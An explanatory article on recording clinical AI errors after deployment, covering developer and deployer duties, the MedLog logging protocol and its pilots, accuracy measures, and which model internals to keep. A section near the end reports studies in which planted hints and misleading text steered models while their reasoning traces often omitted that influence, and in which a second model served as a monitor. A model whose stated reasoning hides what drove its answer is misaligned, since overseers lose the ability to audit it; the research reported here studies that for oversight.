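# Logging the errors of clinical AI after deployment, and who is responsible for it

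## What is an error log for a clinical model, and who are the developer and the deployer?

An error log for a clinical model records the wrong outputs that a machine-learning model gives about patients, and the grounds for calling each one wrong. Hospitals use such models to predict who will fall ill, to read scans and to write notes. Developers usually test them before sale, mostly on past cases. The US regulator of medical devices, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), wrote in its *Request For Public Comment* (2025) that such tests "are not designed to predict behavior in dynamic, real-world environments". So somebody has to keep checking the model once it is in use on patients. This requires records and an organisation to keep and read them. That organisation could be the company that made the model, the hospital that uses it, or both.

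Most of the tools are of three kinds. A risk score turns data already in a patient's record into a number, and software sends an alert when the number passes a threshold. One example is the Epic Deterioration Index, which comes with the electronic health record software of the American company Epic Systems. Rutgers Health described its use at 11 New Jersey hospitals in *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients*. The index is recalculated every 15 minutes from vital signs, laboratory results, nursing assessments and age. When a patient enters the highest-risk category, the system alerts a rapid response team of critical-care staff, who go to the patient's bedside.

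An AI image reader marks suspected findings on scans, such as bleeding in the brain. It can miss a bleed or mark one that is not there (a false positive). *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on clinical AI after development and cites Rohren and colleagues, who found that false positives varied with the make of the scanner. The review found only 18 studies, few of which followed a model in live use, so much of what people believe about failures after deployment is based on little evidence.

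Language models are programs that learn from large amounts of text and write text in reply to a prompt. They can draft a letter or advise a clinician on a diagnosis, but their most common use in American health systems is drafting consultation notes. A 2026 survey put adoption of AI for note-taking at 68% (Fierce Healthcare, *Health system AI adoption surges in 2026 with execs reporting increased ROI*). A drafted note can contain a fluent sentence that is false, and the doctor sees no number on the screen indicating that it may be wrong.

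### Developer and deployer

The developer is the company or team that makes the model. The deployer is the hospital, clinic or health system that uses it on its patients. Device law calls the developer the manufacturer, and the EU's AI Act calls it the provider. The European Commission's *Article 3* page gives the Act's definitions. A provider is a body that develops an AI system, or commissions one, and then sells it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer is a body using an AI system "under its authority". Both roles carry legal duties.

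Even when a company sells a hospital a finished product, the hospital makes choices that determine what the tool does. Robert Wood Johnson University Hospital, where the New Jersey group first tried the Epic index, set up a committee to see how often the alerts fired and for whom. Becker's Hospital Review reported that the committee adjusted for oversensitivity and settled on three tiers, with red for scores of 60 or higher. The committee also chose to send alerts to the rapid response team instead of the attending doctor or the bedside nurse. If a patient with a score of 58 worsened without a red alert, Epic's model and the committee's choice of 60 would each be part of the explanation.

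Some hospitals are both developer and deployer. DIHI, the innovation institute of Duke University's health system, has its own deterioration alert, which updates its predictions every 20 minutes and pages staff about patients above a threshold. The EU definition of putting a system into service includes supply "for own use", so a European hospital that built such a tool for its own wards would be both provider and deployer, with no separate vendor to take problems to.

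Other products involve a third company. A firm that sells a note-drafting tool may build it on another company's general-purpose language model, which makes the firm a "downstream provider" under the AI Act. The hospital then has a contract with the firm, and the firm has one with the model's maker. If the maker updates the model, the notes can change without any action by the firm or the hospital.

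Local tuning mixes the roles of developer and deployer in a less obvious way. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the second version of Epic's model for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, at four US health systems. Each system had first tuned the model on data from its own past patients. According to Epic, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using this version by August 2025. One product name can therefore cover many different models, and a fault in one may come from Epic's design or from the hospital's past patient data.

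### Four records that people confuse

The event log is the most complete. Software writes an entry every time a person or an automatic process uses the model, whether the output is right or wrong. In *A global log for medical AI*, Noori, Boussina and colleagues (2025) propose a common format for these logs, called MedLog. The logs get large. They logged an intensive-care alert in Bern for 114 days and collected 223,840 entries from 212 patients, an average of more than a thousand per patient. At UC San Diego Health, a language model uses patients' charts to answer questions for a report on sepsis care. The median there was 63 entries per patient, because every call to the model counts as a use.

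The error log contains the entries in the event log that someone has judged wrong, along with the judgement and the reasons for it. In ordinary computing, an error log instead lists crashes and failed connections. A clinical model can run without any technical fault and still predict a low risk for a patient who is about to collapse. The software does not mark that output as a mistake at the time. The evidence comes later, with a diagnosis or a transfer to intensive care, so errors are logged after they happen, sometimes by weeks.

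Hospitals already keep an audit log of the electronic health record, which shows who opened which patient's record and when. This can't serve as an error log for a clinical model because, as Noori and colleagues write, such logs "do not capture AI model usage". For example, an audit log can show that a nurse opened a chart at 02:10, but not the risk score that the model had computed at 02:00.

An incident report is a person's written account of harm or near-harm to a patient, sent to the hospital, the developer or a regulator. It depends on somebody noticing the harm and suspecting the model. Staff easily notice false alarms because they interrupt work, but when the model fails to sound an alarm, there is no interruption to alert them to the error.

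### Measuring how often a model is wrong

To call an output wrong, one needs a correct answer to compare it with, usually called the ground truth. The FDA prefers the term "reference standard", which its glossary of digital health terms defines as the best available method for establishing the true state of whatever is being examined. According to The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital doctors, the events that serve as ground truth for the Epic Deterioration Index are a rapid response call, a transfer to intensive care, a cardiac arrest and death.

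The "best available" label can still be poor. Staff decide whether to make a rapid response call, and an alert can prompt them to make one. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if staff took a culture and gave antibiotics, so a patient whose sepsis nobody treated counted as not having it. If a model missed the same patient, its prediction would be counted as correct.

The table shows an invented example in which a model has sorted 1,000 patients into three risk bands. The last column shows another 1,000 patients two years later. The model has not changed, and it puts the same number of patients in each band as before.

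| Band | Predicted risk | Patients | Deteriorated, first year | Deteriorated, third year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High (alert fires) | 15% | 200 | 30 | 60 |
| Middle | 5% | 300 | 15 | 30 |
| Low | 1% | 500 | 5 | 10 |
| All | | 1,000 | 50 | 100 |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the model flags. In the first year the alert fires for 30 of the 50 patients who deteriorate, so sensitivity is 60% and the model misses 20 patients. The alert also fires for 170 patients who stay well, so 15% of the patients it flags deteriorate. That share is plausible, since between 13% and 26% of the patients flagged by Epic's second sepsis model went on to have sepsis, depending on the health system, at the threshold that gave 60% sensitivity.

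AUROC measures how often the model puts a randomly chosen patient who deteriorated in a higher band than a randomly chosen patient who did not, counting a tie as half. It was 0.77 for the first-year patients, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Epic's second sepsis model scored between 0.82 and 0.92 at the four health systems. Earlier tests of its first version had ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*.

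A hospital cannot tell from a good AUROC how many patients its own alert will miss, because AUROC does not depend on the alert threshold. To catch 60% of sepsis cases with the second version of Epic's sepsis model, the University of Michigan needed a threshold of 14, while Emory Healthcare in Georgia needed 37. Michigan would have caught fewer than 60% if it had used Emory's threshold.

Calibration is the match between predicted risks and actual rates. In the FDA's example, if a well-calibrated model predicts a 20% risk of breast cancer for each of 100 patients, about 20 of them should turn out to have it. In its first year, the invented model predicts a 15% risk of deterioration for each of 200 patients, and 30 of them deteriorate, so it is perfectly calibrated.

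By the third year, the real risk in every band is double the prediction, perhaps because the hospital has begun to admit sicker people. This is the effect of drift, a change over time in the patients, the data or the way care is given that can make a fixed model less accurate. Sensitivity is still 60% and AUROC has risen slightly to 0.79, but the number of patients missed has gone from 20 to 40. A hospital that watched only sensitivity and AUROC would see no problem. Chi and colleagues, whose work El Arab and colleagues review, found that calibration could also worsen in real models while their ability to rank patients stayed fairly stable.

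### The alert that stayed silent

A hypothetical hospital buys a deterioration alert from a vendor. The model recalculates every patient's risk every 15 minutes, and the system pages the rapid response team when a score reaches 60, a threshold the hospital chose. The record system displays the latest score and overwrites it with the next. Nobody keeps a log of the scores or the pages.

A 71-year-old woman comes into hospital on Monday with pneumonia. Early on Wednesday morning her blood pressure starts to fall, but the team receives no page. At 05:40 a nurse finds her confused and grey and calls for help. An hour later she is on a ventilator in intensive care.

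By nine o'clock the hospital has her blood pressures and laboratory results, with their times, and an audit log showing who opened her record overnight. It also knows its own threshold, and the doctor on duty is sure that no page came after midnight. The developer does not know that this patient exists, but it knows how it built the model, which inputs the model takes, how well the model did in tests, and perhaps what other customers have complained about.

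Neither of them knows what the model did between midnight and 05:40. Several explanations fit, and most have a counterpart in a real system:

- The model had no usable score for her because an input was missing. Epic's second sepsis model cannot give accurate predictions in the first hour of care without a blood count. At the University of Michigan, 30% of patients with sepsis met the criteria for it within that hour and without that test.
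- The score was low because her laboratory results were old. In Bern, among patients whose circulation failed within the next eight hours, the average predicted risk fell from 0.18 to 0.01 as the time since the last laboratory test grew from under 2 hours to over 22. Noori and colleagues think the model had partly learned to treat a recent test as a sign that doctors were worried. An earlier check on old data had found only a minor effect, but it had left out the moments when key measurements were missing.
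- The score reached 57 and stayed there.
- The score had passed 60 late on Tuesday evening, the team had come and found her well, and the system had then muted further pages. Duke's alert goes quiet for six hours after each notification, to spare staff from repeated alarms and let new data come in.
- The score passed 60 at 02:00 and the page got lost on its way to the team.

Who needs to fix what depends on which of these happened. If the model scored her at 4 because it used day-old blood tests, the developer has a fault to fix and other customers to warn. If the score was 57, the hospital has reason to review its threshold, and if the page was muted, it has reason to review the six-hour rule. A lost page might be the fault of either, depending on who built the link between the model and the pagers. The 02:00 score would settle most of this, but it disappeared at 02:15. The nurse may well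 file an incident report about a patient whose decline went unnoticed for hours, but she has little reason to mention the model, which as far as she could see did nothing.

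## What should be recorded each time a model is used?

The hospital in that story needed an entry in an event log for 02:00 on Wednesday. The most detailed public design for such entries is MedLog, which Noori and colleagues first proposed in October 2025. It is an open protocol, a published set of rules that any hospital or company can build into its software for free. The idea comes from syslog, a format computers have used for decades to send short event reports to a central server. The team, led from Harvard Medical School, revised MedLog in 2026 after trying it in four health systems. Zitnik Lab's *MedLog* (2026) announced the new version in June, and *Nature* published the study on 8 December, according to Harvard Medical School's *Monitoring Medical AI in the Real World*.

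MedLog creates one record each time a model is used, with nine fields: header, model, user, target, inputs, artifacts, outputs, outcomes and feedback. A system that created records only when an alert fired would have no record of the woman with pneumonia, because no alert fired for her.

### A record of the silent alert

Suppose the hospital had kept a MedLog, and old blood tests had caused the silence. The record for 02:00 might look like this. The last column gives a question that nobody could answer without that field.

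| Field | Entry for 02:00 on Wednesday | Question lost without it |
|---|---|---|
| Header | Run 7f3a, started 02:00:00, from the ward scoring server | Did the model run at all? |
| Model | Deterioration score, version 2.3, local tuning of March, paging threshold 60 | Did the alerts change because of an update? |
| User | Automatic 15-minute job; pages go to the rapid response team | Who should have received a warning? |
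| Target | Patient code 48213, female, 71, Ward 6 | Does the model miss more women, or more old people? |
| Inputs | Blood pressure 98/54 and heart rate 112 at 01:50; nursing assessment at 22:00; blood tests from 05:10 on Tuesday | Was the model working from old data? |
| Artifacts | How far each input raised or lowered the score | Which input kept the score down? |
| Outputs | Score of 38, on the chart from 02:00:04; no page, because the score was under 60 | Did the model fail to warn, or did the page get lost? |
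| Outcomes | 05:40, emergency call; 06:40, ventilator in intensive care; day 19, final diagnosis of septic shock | Was the score wrong? |
| Feedback | Thursday, ward doctor: pressure had been falling since 01:00, expected a page | Did the staff disagree with the model, and why? |

With this record, the hospital could have answered most of its questions by nine o'clock. The score was 38, so a threshold of 55 would not have helped. No page was due, so the pagers were not at fault. The blood tests were nearly 21 hours old and had lowered the score, so the case should go to the developer. The hospital could search the same night's log for other patients with old blood tests and low scores. If the six-hour mute had been the cause, the outputs field would have shown a score of, say, 64 and a page held back until 03:40.

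The model field should record the product name, the version, any local tuning and the paging threshold. A hospital can change the threshold without changing the model, and this may affect patients as much as a change to the model would.

The user and the target are often different people. When a doctor asks a language model to draft a letter, the doctor is the user and the patient is the target. When a patient asks a chatbot about her own symptoms, she is both. Recording the target lets a hospital compare a model's performance across patient groups, which it can't do with anonymous scores. In Bern, the model's AUROC for circulatory failure was 0.81 for women and 0.87 for men.

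For inputs, the time of each measurement matters as much as its value. The Bern log included the time since the last measurement for every laboratory test the model used. Copying all inputs into every record takes a lot of space and spreads private data, so Noori and colleagues recommend storing pointers to data held elsewhere. This works only if the data don't change. A pointer to "the latest score" would have been useless in the woman's case, because the record system overwrote the score 15 minutes later. One remedy is to use an address computed from the content, which stops matching if the content changes.

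Zitnik Lab's *MedLog API Specification*, the programmers' guide to sending data to the log, describes an output as content shown to a human user. The outputs field therefore does not cover a page that the system decided not to send. A hospital that wants to explain why no page was sent has to log that decision and the reason for it, as in the table above.

Outcomes are what happened to the patient, while feedback is what a user thought of the output. The two can conflict, and feedback is often missing. In Ho Chi Minh City, where the study asked for feedback, clinicians commented on 1,105 of 3,406 records.

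### Building the record from messages

Some of the nine fields cannot be filled in when a model is used, because facts such as the outcome do not exist yet. MedLog therefore builds each record from separate messages. The specification has one kind of message for the start of a run, which contains the model, user, target and inputs, and other kinds for an internal artifact, an output, an outcome and a piece of feedback. Every message has a timestamp and its own identifier, and all the messages from one run can share a run identifier. A message can also give the identifier of an earlier message that it adds to.

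In the woman's case, the start message arrives at 02:00:00, and the artifact and output messages follow within seconds. Outcome messages come at 05:40 and 06:40. The doctor's comment arrives on Thursday, and the final diagnosis more than two weeks later. The shared run identifier links them all to the score of 38.

This design leaves a trace when a run fails. If the scoring server crashes at 02:00:02, the log contains a start message with no output, and the hospital can search for these unmatched messages every morning. If the server was already down at 02:00, there is no start message, but the hospital can still spot the failure because a score that updates every 15 minutes should leave 96 records per patient per day. A note-drafting tool doesn't run on a regular schedule, so if one of its uses never reaches the log, the hospital can't detect the missing record this way.

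The messages are write-once, so a correction is a new message and the old one stays. If a pathologist revises the diagnosis a month later, the log will hold both versions with their dates. This makes it harder for anyone to alter a record after an accident.

Sending messages separately also means that logging doesn't have to delay care. Noori and colleagues advise hospitals to write the log in the background so that it never holds up an alert. A clinic with a poor connection can keep messages on the device and send them later. The clinic can also start by logging only the header, model and outputs, but it would then have to work out which patient a score was about from the time and place of the visit.

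Version 0.0.1 of the specification requires each message to have its own identifier, but makes the run identifier and the link to an earlier message optional. A hospital that omits both may have outcomes that it can't match to any score. Whoever installs the system must also decide which scores each outcome applies to. The woman had 23 scores between midnight and 05:40, and her transfer to intensive care is relevant to all of them. The Bern analysis used an eight-hour window before the circulatory failure, which covers 96 records at one prediction every five minutes.

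### The four pilots

The designers tried MedLog on four very different models. In Bern it logged BEACON, which warns of circulatory and respiratory failure in intensive care. In Ho Chi Minh City it logged a model that predicts worsening tetanus from a pulse sensor on the patient. The San Diego model is the language model for sepsis reporting, and the New York model, made by Epic, predicts which patients will miss an appointment.

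| Pilot | Length | Patients | Records | Records per day | Records per patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bern | 114 days | 212 | 223,840 | 1,964 | 1,056 |
| Ho Chi Minh City | – | 15 | 3,406 | – | 227 |
| San Diego | 3 months | 48 | 3,766 | 41 | 78 |
| New York | 8 months | 791,319 | 2,914,264 | 11,895 | 3.7 |

For the Vietnamese pilot, which followed 15 patients from enrolment, a count per patient is more informative than a count per day. *OUCRU Vietnam contributes to international research on safer medical AI* (Nguyen, 2026) reports over 3.1 million records across the four pilots, about 93% of them predictions about missed appointments in New York. The evidence on patients at risk of dying comes from 227 people in Bern and Ho Chi Minh City.

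The number of records depends mostly on how often the software calls the model. BEACON makes a prediction every five minutes, or 288 a day for each patient, so 1,964 records a day corresponds to an average of about seven study patients in the unit at once. In San Diego, the language model answers each question seven times and the most common answer is used. Each answer is a separate record, so 48 patients produced thousands of records.

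The sites also differed in what they counted as a record. Bern kept every prediction. The New York count includes only the last prediction before each appointment. The model also runs at booking and every night in the final week, so a complete log would be several times larger. In Ho Chi Minh City, the software created a record only when the predicted probability passed 50% and an alert went out. Reviewers could not have used that log to find out why an alert failed to go out, because it would have had no entry for a patient whom the model wrongly scored at 30%.

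The same weakness could return if a hospital logs less to save space. In a hospital with 400 patients, one deterioration model that updates its scores every 15 minutes would create 38,400 records a day. Noori and colleagues estimate that MedLog would need gigabytes to terabytes of storage per hospital per day, compared with kilobytes to gigabytes for syslog. They suggest logging everything during a pilot and after a major update, then logging only a sample or the cases that look risky, and deleting details sooner than summaries. They also warn that logging by risk favours cases already known to be unusual. For a deterioration alert, it is safer to save space by dropping the bulky details and keeping every score, since the patients the model misses are those it scored low.

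### The first hour in Bern

The clearest case of a log leading to a change in an alert comes from Bern. In the records, 16.5% of BEACON's alarms fell in the first hour after admission to intensive care. That is over 14 times the share expected if alarms were spread evenly over the average patient's roughly 88 hours of predictions.

Some of this clustering probably comes from the alarm rules. BEACON sounds an alarm when a patient's risk passes a threshold, then stays silent for a set period, and the silences get longer for patients who remain at high risk. A patient who arrives very ill will therefore set off an alarm at once and fewer alarms later. Those early alarms may be correct but are of little use, because patients newly admitted to intensive care usually have staff at the bedside already.

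The team used the finding to write an abstention policy, under which BEACON withholds its alarms at the start of a stay. A developer would probably not have seen the need for this from AUROC, which doesn't account for what staff are doing when an alarm sounds. Identifying the problem required a log of the time of every alarm and every admission.

The policy also means that a patient whose circulation fails during the muted period will get no alarm, so the hospital has deliberately created some silent alerts. If BEACON keeps scoring and logging during that time, the hospital can count the patients affected and shorten the period if there are too many.

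### Older logs and the new ISO standard

Hospitals already run several kinds of log, but the oldest, syslog, is poorly suited to recording a clinical model's errors. A syslog message gives the time, the machine, the program and a severity level, followed by free text. The sender sets the severity when sending the message, so a score of 38 for a patient who will be on a ventilator by morning would be sent as routine information. Syslog has no standard way to attach the outcome later. It also sends plain text without encryption by default, which is unsuitable for patient data.

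The health record's audit log also lacks her score, but Noori and colleagues treat it as a precedent for MedLog. Hospitals already log every click in the health record, so event logging on this scale is feasible. Researchers have used those logs to study staff workload and delays in care.

FHIR, the main modern standard for exchanging health records, comes closer. Two of its standard building blocks, called resources, are relevant here. AuditEvent records that a person or program did something, such as reading a file. Its "outcome" element records only whether the operation succeeded, so the 02:00 run would count as a success. Provenance records where a piece of data came from. It could show that version 2.3 of the model produced the score of 38 from certain inputs, but it has no dedicated place for what happened to the patient or what the doctor thought.

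An AI image reader can save its findings in DICOM, the standard format for medical images. The findings are then stored with the scan, along with the name and version of the algorithm. This is a good record of the output, but it does not by itself show whether the radiologist looked at the findings before signing the report, or whether a bleed was found the next day.

A hospital could build most of a MedLog record by combining these standards, and MedLog's designers encourage this. They map the record onto FHIR resources such as AuditEvent, Patient and Observation, and say that existing software can carry the messages. MedLog adds an agreement that every use gets one record with the same nine fields, including the two that people complete later.

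The newest standard, ISO/IEC 24970, covers event logging in all kinds of AI systems. According to StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*, it sets out common capabilities, requirements and an information model, for use alongside a risk management system. Voting on the draft closed on 11 February 2026, according to *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* from ISS, the Serbian standards institute. The international text appears to be finished or nearly finished, since StandICT.eu now lists a final draft and *Artificial intelligence* from DIN, the German standards body, already dates the standard 2026. The European edition will take longer, and is planned for publication on 14 June 2027, according to iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence*.

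ISO/IEC 24970 is written for every industry, so it is unlikely to specify clinical details such as which outcomes to link to a sepsis score and how long to wait for them. Hospitals could therefore use the ISO standard for the log's general requirements and MedLog for what to record in it.

### How strong is the case for MedLog?

The evidence comes from MedLog's own designers. The study's authors include the people who led the pilots, and three of the four models came from groups they belong to. They had access to the models' code and the hospitals' data, and they wanted the log to work. Epic made the New York model and employs one of the study's authors. A small hospital using a vendor's closed product would find logging harder. Noori and colleagues suggest that it could place software between the record system and the model to copy each request and reply, but this would miss the steps inside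 the vendor's product.

The pilots also support event logging in general more strongly than they support MedLog's format. In Bern, the predictions were already in a research database, and the MedLog records pointed to it. An analyst with any complete table of predictions, alarms and admission times could have found the cluster in the first hour. The special advantage of a common format would be that analysts could compare one model across many hospitals, but the pilots did not try this because each site ran a different model. The second version of Epic's sepsis model, which hundreds of hospitals use with different local tuning, would be a good test. The designers adapted MedLog to each site and say that standards for exchanging records between sites still need work. They have published the protocol and the code so that others can try them.

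Hospitals can often link outputs to outcomes only in part. A patient may go home and have a stroke three months later in another city, where a different hospital holds the record. Even when the log contains the outcome, the cause may be unclear. In Bern, the chance of a new lactate test (a blood test for failing circulation) within four hours was 74% after an alarm, compared with 60% at other times. The alarms may have prompted the tests, or the doctors may have noticed for themselves the decline that triggered the alarms. Noori and colleagues accept that the log records which event came first but cannot establish that one caused the other. They suggest grading each link by the strength of the evidence for it, which is sensible but leaves the grading to the hospital.

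No pilot was designed to test whether logging reduces injuries. The Bern pilot was part of a randomised trial that measures deaths within 28 days, but the trial compares care with and without BEACON's alerts, and MedLog recorded only the patients in the group with alerts. Any reduction in deaths in that group will be attributed to the alerts. In Ho Chi Minh City, the alerts went to a study doctor who was not treating the patients. The San Diego model fills in a report on care that patients have already received, and the New York model deals with appointments.

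Marinka Zitnik, one of the study's senior authors, told Harvard Medical School that MedLog lets researchers find out whether patients benefit from AI. On this view, the log is a measuring tool, and a hospital should judge it by whether it reveals faults that people can fix. That standard is reasonable for a first study, and the Bern alarms meet it. Evidence of effects on patients' health is also scarce for the models themselves. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, found that only three of the AI devices cleared in the United States had been evaluated on outcomes such as death, illness or readmission. Still, a log takes money and staff time, and hospitals have no published estimate yet of how many injuries one would prevent.

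The log also creates risks. Large numbers of inputs and outputs could help an attacker copy a vendor's model or work out whose data went into training it, so vendors have a reason to resist logging. Noori and colleagues propose technical safeguards and agreements against reverse engineering. They also expect some people to improve the figures without improving care, for example by narrowing the definition of an adverse event, and they advise hospitals to settle the analysis plan in advance.

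Some uses will not be logged. In a survey across 109 countries that Nguyen cites, 48% of clinicians said they used AI in their work. When a clinician uses a consumer chatbot on a personal phone to ask about a patient, the hospital's MedLog does not record it.

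## Which internal states of a model are worth keeping?

The artifacts field in the 02:00 record showed only how far each input had raised or lowered the woman's score, which was enough to point to her old blood tests. A language model can produce far more on the way to an answer, including pages of text. Noori and colleagues make the field optional. A hospital should choose what to keep based on what an investigator could do with each item after an error.

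| Internal state | What an investigator can do with it | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Exact configuration: model version, prompt, sampling settings | Rerun the case; check whether errors began with an update | Why this version gave a wrong answer |
| Confidence score | Pick out doubtful outputs and near misses | Errors made with high confidence |
| Embedding: the list of numbers into which a model turns an input | Find past patients who looked similar to the model, or see that this one was unusual | Which fact about the patient made the difference |
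| Attribution map: a score or heatmap of how much each part of the input mattered | Decide which input to check first | Whether the output was right |
| Retrieved documents | Check that the model had the correct, current source | Whether the model used it |
| Reasoning trace: text the model writes before its answer | Find a misread fact or a faulty step to test | That the written steps produced the answer |
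| Tool calls, such as a request to a calculator | Check the numbers sent and the result returned | Why the model sent those numbers |
| Memory snapshot: what the system had stored from earlier sessions | See whether an outdated fact was available to the model | Whether that fact affected the answer |

The model's configuration, including the prompt and sampling settings, is worth keeping for every use. It takes little space, and without it an investigator can't tell which model produced the other logged data. The prompt includes any hidden instructions that the developer adds to the doctor's question. The sampling settings control how randomly the model chooses each word.

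### A wrong insulin dose

Suppose a hospital uses a language model to answer questions about doses. The model searches the hospital's protocols, reads the patient's weight from the record and uses a calculator to do the arithmetic. A doctor asks how much long-acting insulin to give an 80 kg man with failing kidneys. The right answer at this hypothetical hospital is 10 units, but the model answers 20, which could make his blood sugar dangerously low overnight.

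The hospital has two insulin protocols, both of which give half the daily total as long-acting insulin. The general protocol gives 0.5 units per kilogram a day, and the kidney protocol gives 0.25 because failing kidneys clear insulin slowly. The log shows whether the model reached a long-acting dose of 20 units by applying the general protocol correctly or by using the kidney protocol without halving the total.

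| Logged item | Bad retrieval | Bad calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Search text | long-acting insulin, 80 kg | long-acting insulin, 80 kg, kidney failure |
| Document retrieved | General protocol, version 4 | Kidney protocol, version 2 |
| Sent to calculator | 0.5 × 80 ÷ 2 | 0.25 × 80 |
| Result returned | 20 | 20 |
| Answer to doctor | 20 units | 20 units |

If the retrieval failed, the search step left out the patient's kidney disease, and the hospital should look for other kidney patients who got the general dose. If the calculation was wrong, patients on either protocol may have received double doses, and the investigator can search the log for calculations that didn't halve the dose.

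A retrieved document shows only what text the model was given. To check whether the wrong protocol caused the error, the investigator can replace it with the kidney protocol and rerun the question several times. If the answer is now nearly always 10 units, the retrieval caused the error.

Kishore and Navaneethan (2026), in *From task-specific networks to foundation models in diabetes care*, list retrieval and restricted use of tools among the current safeguards against invented insulin doses, though they rate the evidence for these safeguards as partial and retrospective. Both also help investigators, because ordinary software records what it fetched and calculated. When a model answers from its training alone, the investigator has only the model's explanation to go on.

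### Heatmaps that look right

Doubts about such explanations began with image models. An attribution map, often called a saliency map, is a heatmap laid over a scan. In the late 2010s, Adebayo and colleagues showed that some methods could produce much the same map after they scrambled the model's learned values. Hooker and colleagues removed the areas the maps marked as important and retrained the models. By this test, several methods did about as well as choosing areas at random, according to the history in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026).

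An investigator needs to know whether a saliency map can reveal a particular error. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained two chest X-ray models on images from one US hospital and tested them at that hospital, in California and in Hanoi, on 303,768 decisions per model. Between 47% and 66% of the findings the models flagged were false alarms. The team measured how strongly each map concentrated on the chest, since a map focused elsewhere might signal a mistake. Adding this measure to an error detector based on the model's confidence and tuned at the first hospital never raised the detector's AUROC by more than 0.011.

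In Hanoi, 57% of one model's flags were false alarms. Keeping only the half with the highest confidence lowered that share to 42%, while keeping the half with the most concentrated maps lowered it only to 50%. At the training hospital, selecting by map concentration slightly increased the share of false alarms. Both models had passed the scrambling test, so the maps did reflect what the models had learned. Confidence was also a weak guide, with an AUROC between 0.61 and 0.69 for telling true flags from false ones, but it takes little storage and worked better than the maps.

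Heatmaps may be even less reliable for newer models that look at an image and answer in words. In *Attention Without Grounding*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) hid each small patch of an X-ray in turn and recorded how much the answer changed. For three versions of MedGemma and for Qwen3-VL, hiding the patches that the heatmap marked as important tended to change the answer slightly less than hiding the others (correlations of −0.05 to −0.17). On a second set of X-rays, the correlation for MedGemma was slightly positive. A fifth model's heatmap matched the measured changes a little better, but that model gave the same answer 99% of the time without the image. Two conventional X-ray classifiers did clearly better than chance at locating findings.

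For a risk score, an attribution is easier to check because it points to an input the investigator can look up, such as a day-old blood test. But it doesn't show what the model has learned about that input. In Bern, it took thousands of records to show that the model's predicted risk fell as blood tests got older.

### Reasoning traces that leave things out

Many language models now write a long reasoning trace before the answer the user sees. It reads like an account of how the model reached its answer, and researchers often treat it as one. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify recent papers and found that 14 of the 35 papers on medical AI depended on this assumption.

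The most common test of whether a model's reasoning trace shows what influenced its answer uses a planted hint. Researchers add a suggested answer to a question, pick out the cases where it changes the model's answer, and check whether the trace mentions it. In 2025, Chen and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 models with published weights and found rates from 40% to 90%, so a hospital can't assume a figure for one model holds for another.

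In *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026) applied the test to 8,627 multiple-choice medical questions. They added either an invented clinical fact or a bare statement that a wrong option was correct. The bare statement misled the models more. GPT-5.4 chose the wrong option 49% of the time after the statement and 21% after the invented fact. On a subset of 1,153 questions, two open models mentioned the planted text in 81% to 98% of their traces. The three models' visible answers mentioned it 7% to 90% of the time, least often after the bare statement. A hospital that keeps only the answers would therefore lose much of the evidence that a mistaken note in the record had misled the model.

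Linzmayer and Elhadad also had a second model look for signs that something had misled the first. At a 5% false alarm rate, it caught 78% of the misled answers when reading the better model's traces and at most 32% when reading visible answers. They had written its instructions using the same data, which probably inflates both figures. With general instructions, it caught 46% when reading those traces and at most 18% when reading answers.

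Other experiments test whether the written steps affect the answer. Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, gave 100 exam questions to commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Each model had to quote the phrase in the question that supported each step of its reasoning. The team then blanked out those phrases one at a time, and only about 10% of the deletions changed the answer. Most of the steps may have had no effect on the answer. Alternatively, the models may have used the deleted phrases but reached the same answer without them, because exam questions often contain several clues to the same diagnosis.

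In *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) edited clinical details in questions given to models. After 72.9% of the edits, the reasoning did not mention the new detail and the answer stayed the same, though the rate was lower, at 51%, for a model trained to copy DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. When one question was changed from acute to chronic mountain sickness, a model still wrote about the acute form. Two clinicians checked 197 edited questions and found the original answer still defensible in 98.5% of them, so an unchanged answer was rarely a mistake. It is more worrying that the reasoning described a different patient from the one in the question. The 11 models whose reasoning the team could read were all small by current standards.

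A trace can omit a cause without being false. Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that any short text must leave out part of what a model computes. When they drew 16 traces for the same question from one small model, the chance that at least one mentioned a professor's hint was close to 90%. Drawing more traces barely raised that chance when the hint was hidden in the formatting. Linzmayer and Elhadad took 40 traces that never mentioned the text planted in the question, cut them off partway and attached them to the question without that text. The model still moved towards the wrong answer, so the planted text had shaped the reasoning without appearing in it.

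A trace can also be correct and complete without having caused the answer, as *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) points out. The only way to find out whether it did is to change something and rerun the model. Traces are worth keeping because investigators can use them to decide what to change and to find misleading inputs that don't show in the answers. Investigators should give traces less weight than records made by other software. If the trace in the insulin case contains "reduced dose for kidney failure" but the calculator received 0.5 × 80 ÷ 2, the investigator should believe the calculator's record.

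### Storing a state or recomputing it later

A hospital can save space by storing only the inputs and the configuration, and recomputing the rest if something goes wrong. This works well for a conventional model that the hospital controls. Clalit Health Services in Israel has a model that predicts hospital admissions from 48 inputs. After a new laboratory kit shifted the values of one blood test, Clalit reran the model on past data, with and without a correction. Noori and colleagues report that 18 months after the change, the shift would have moved the predicted risk by more than 0.1% for nearly 10% of patients. Clalit did not need to store an attribution map for every patient, because it still had the model and the data.

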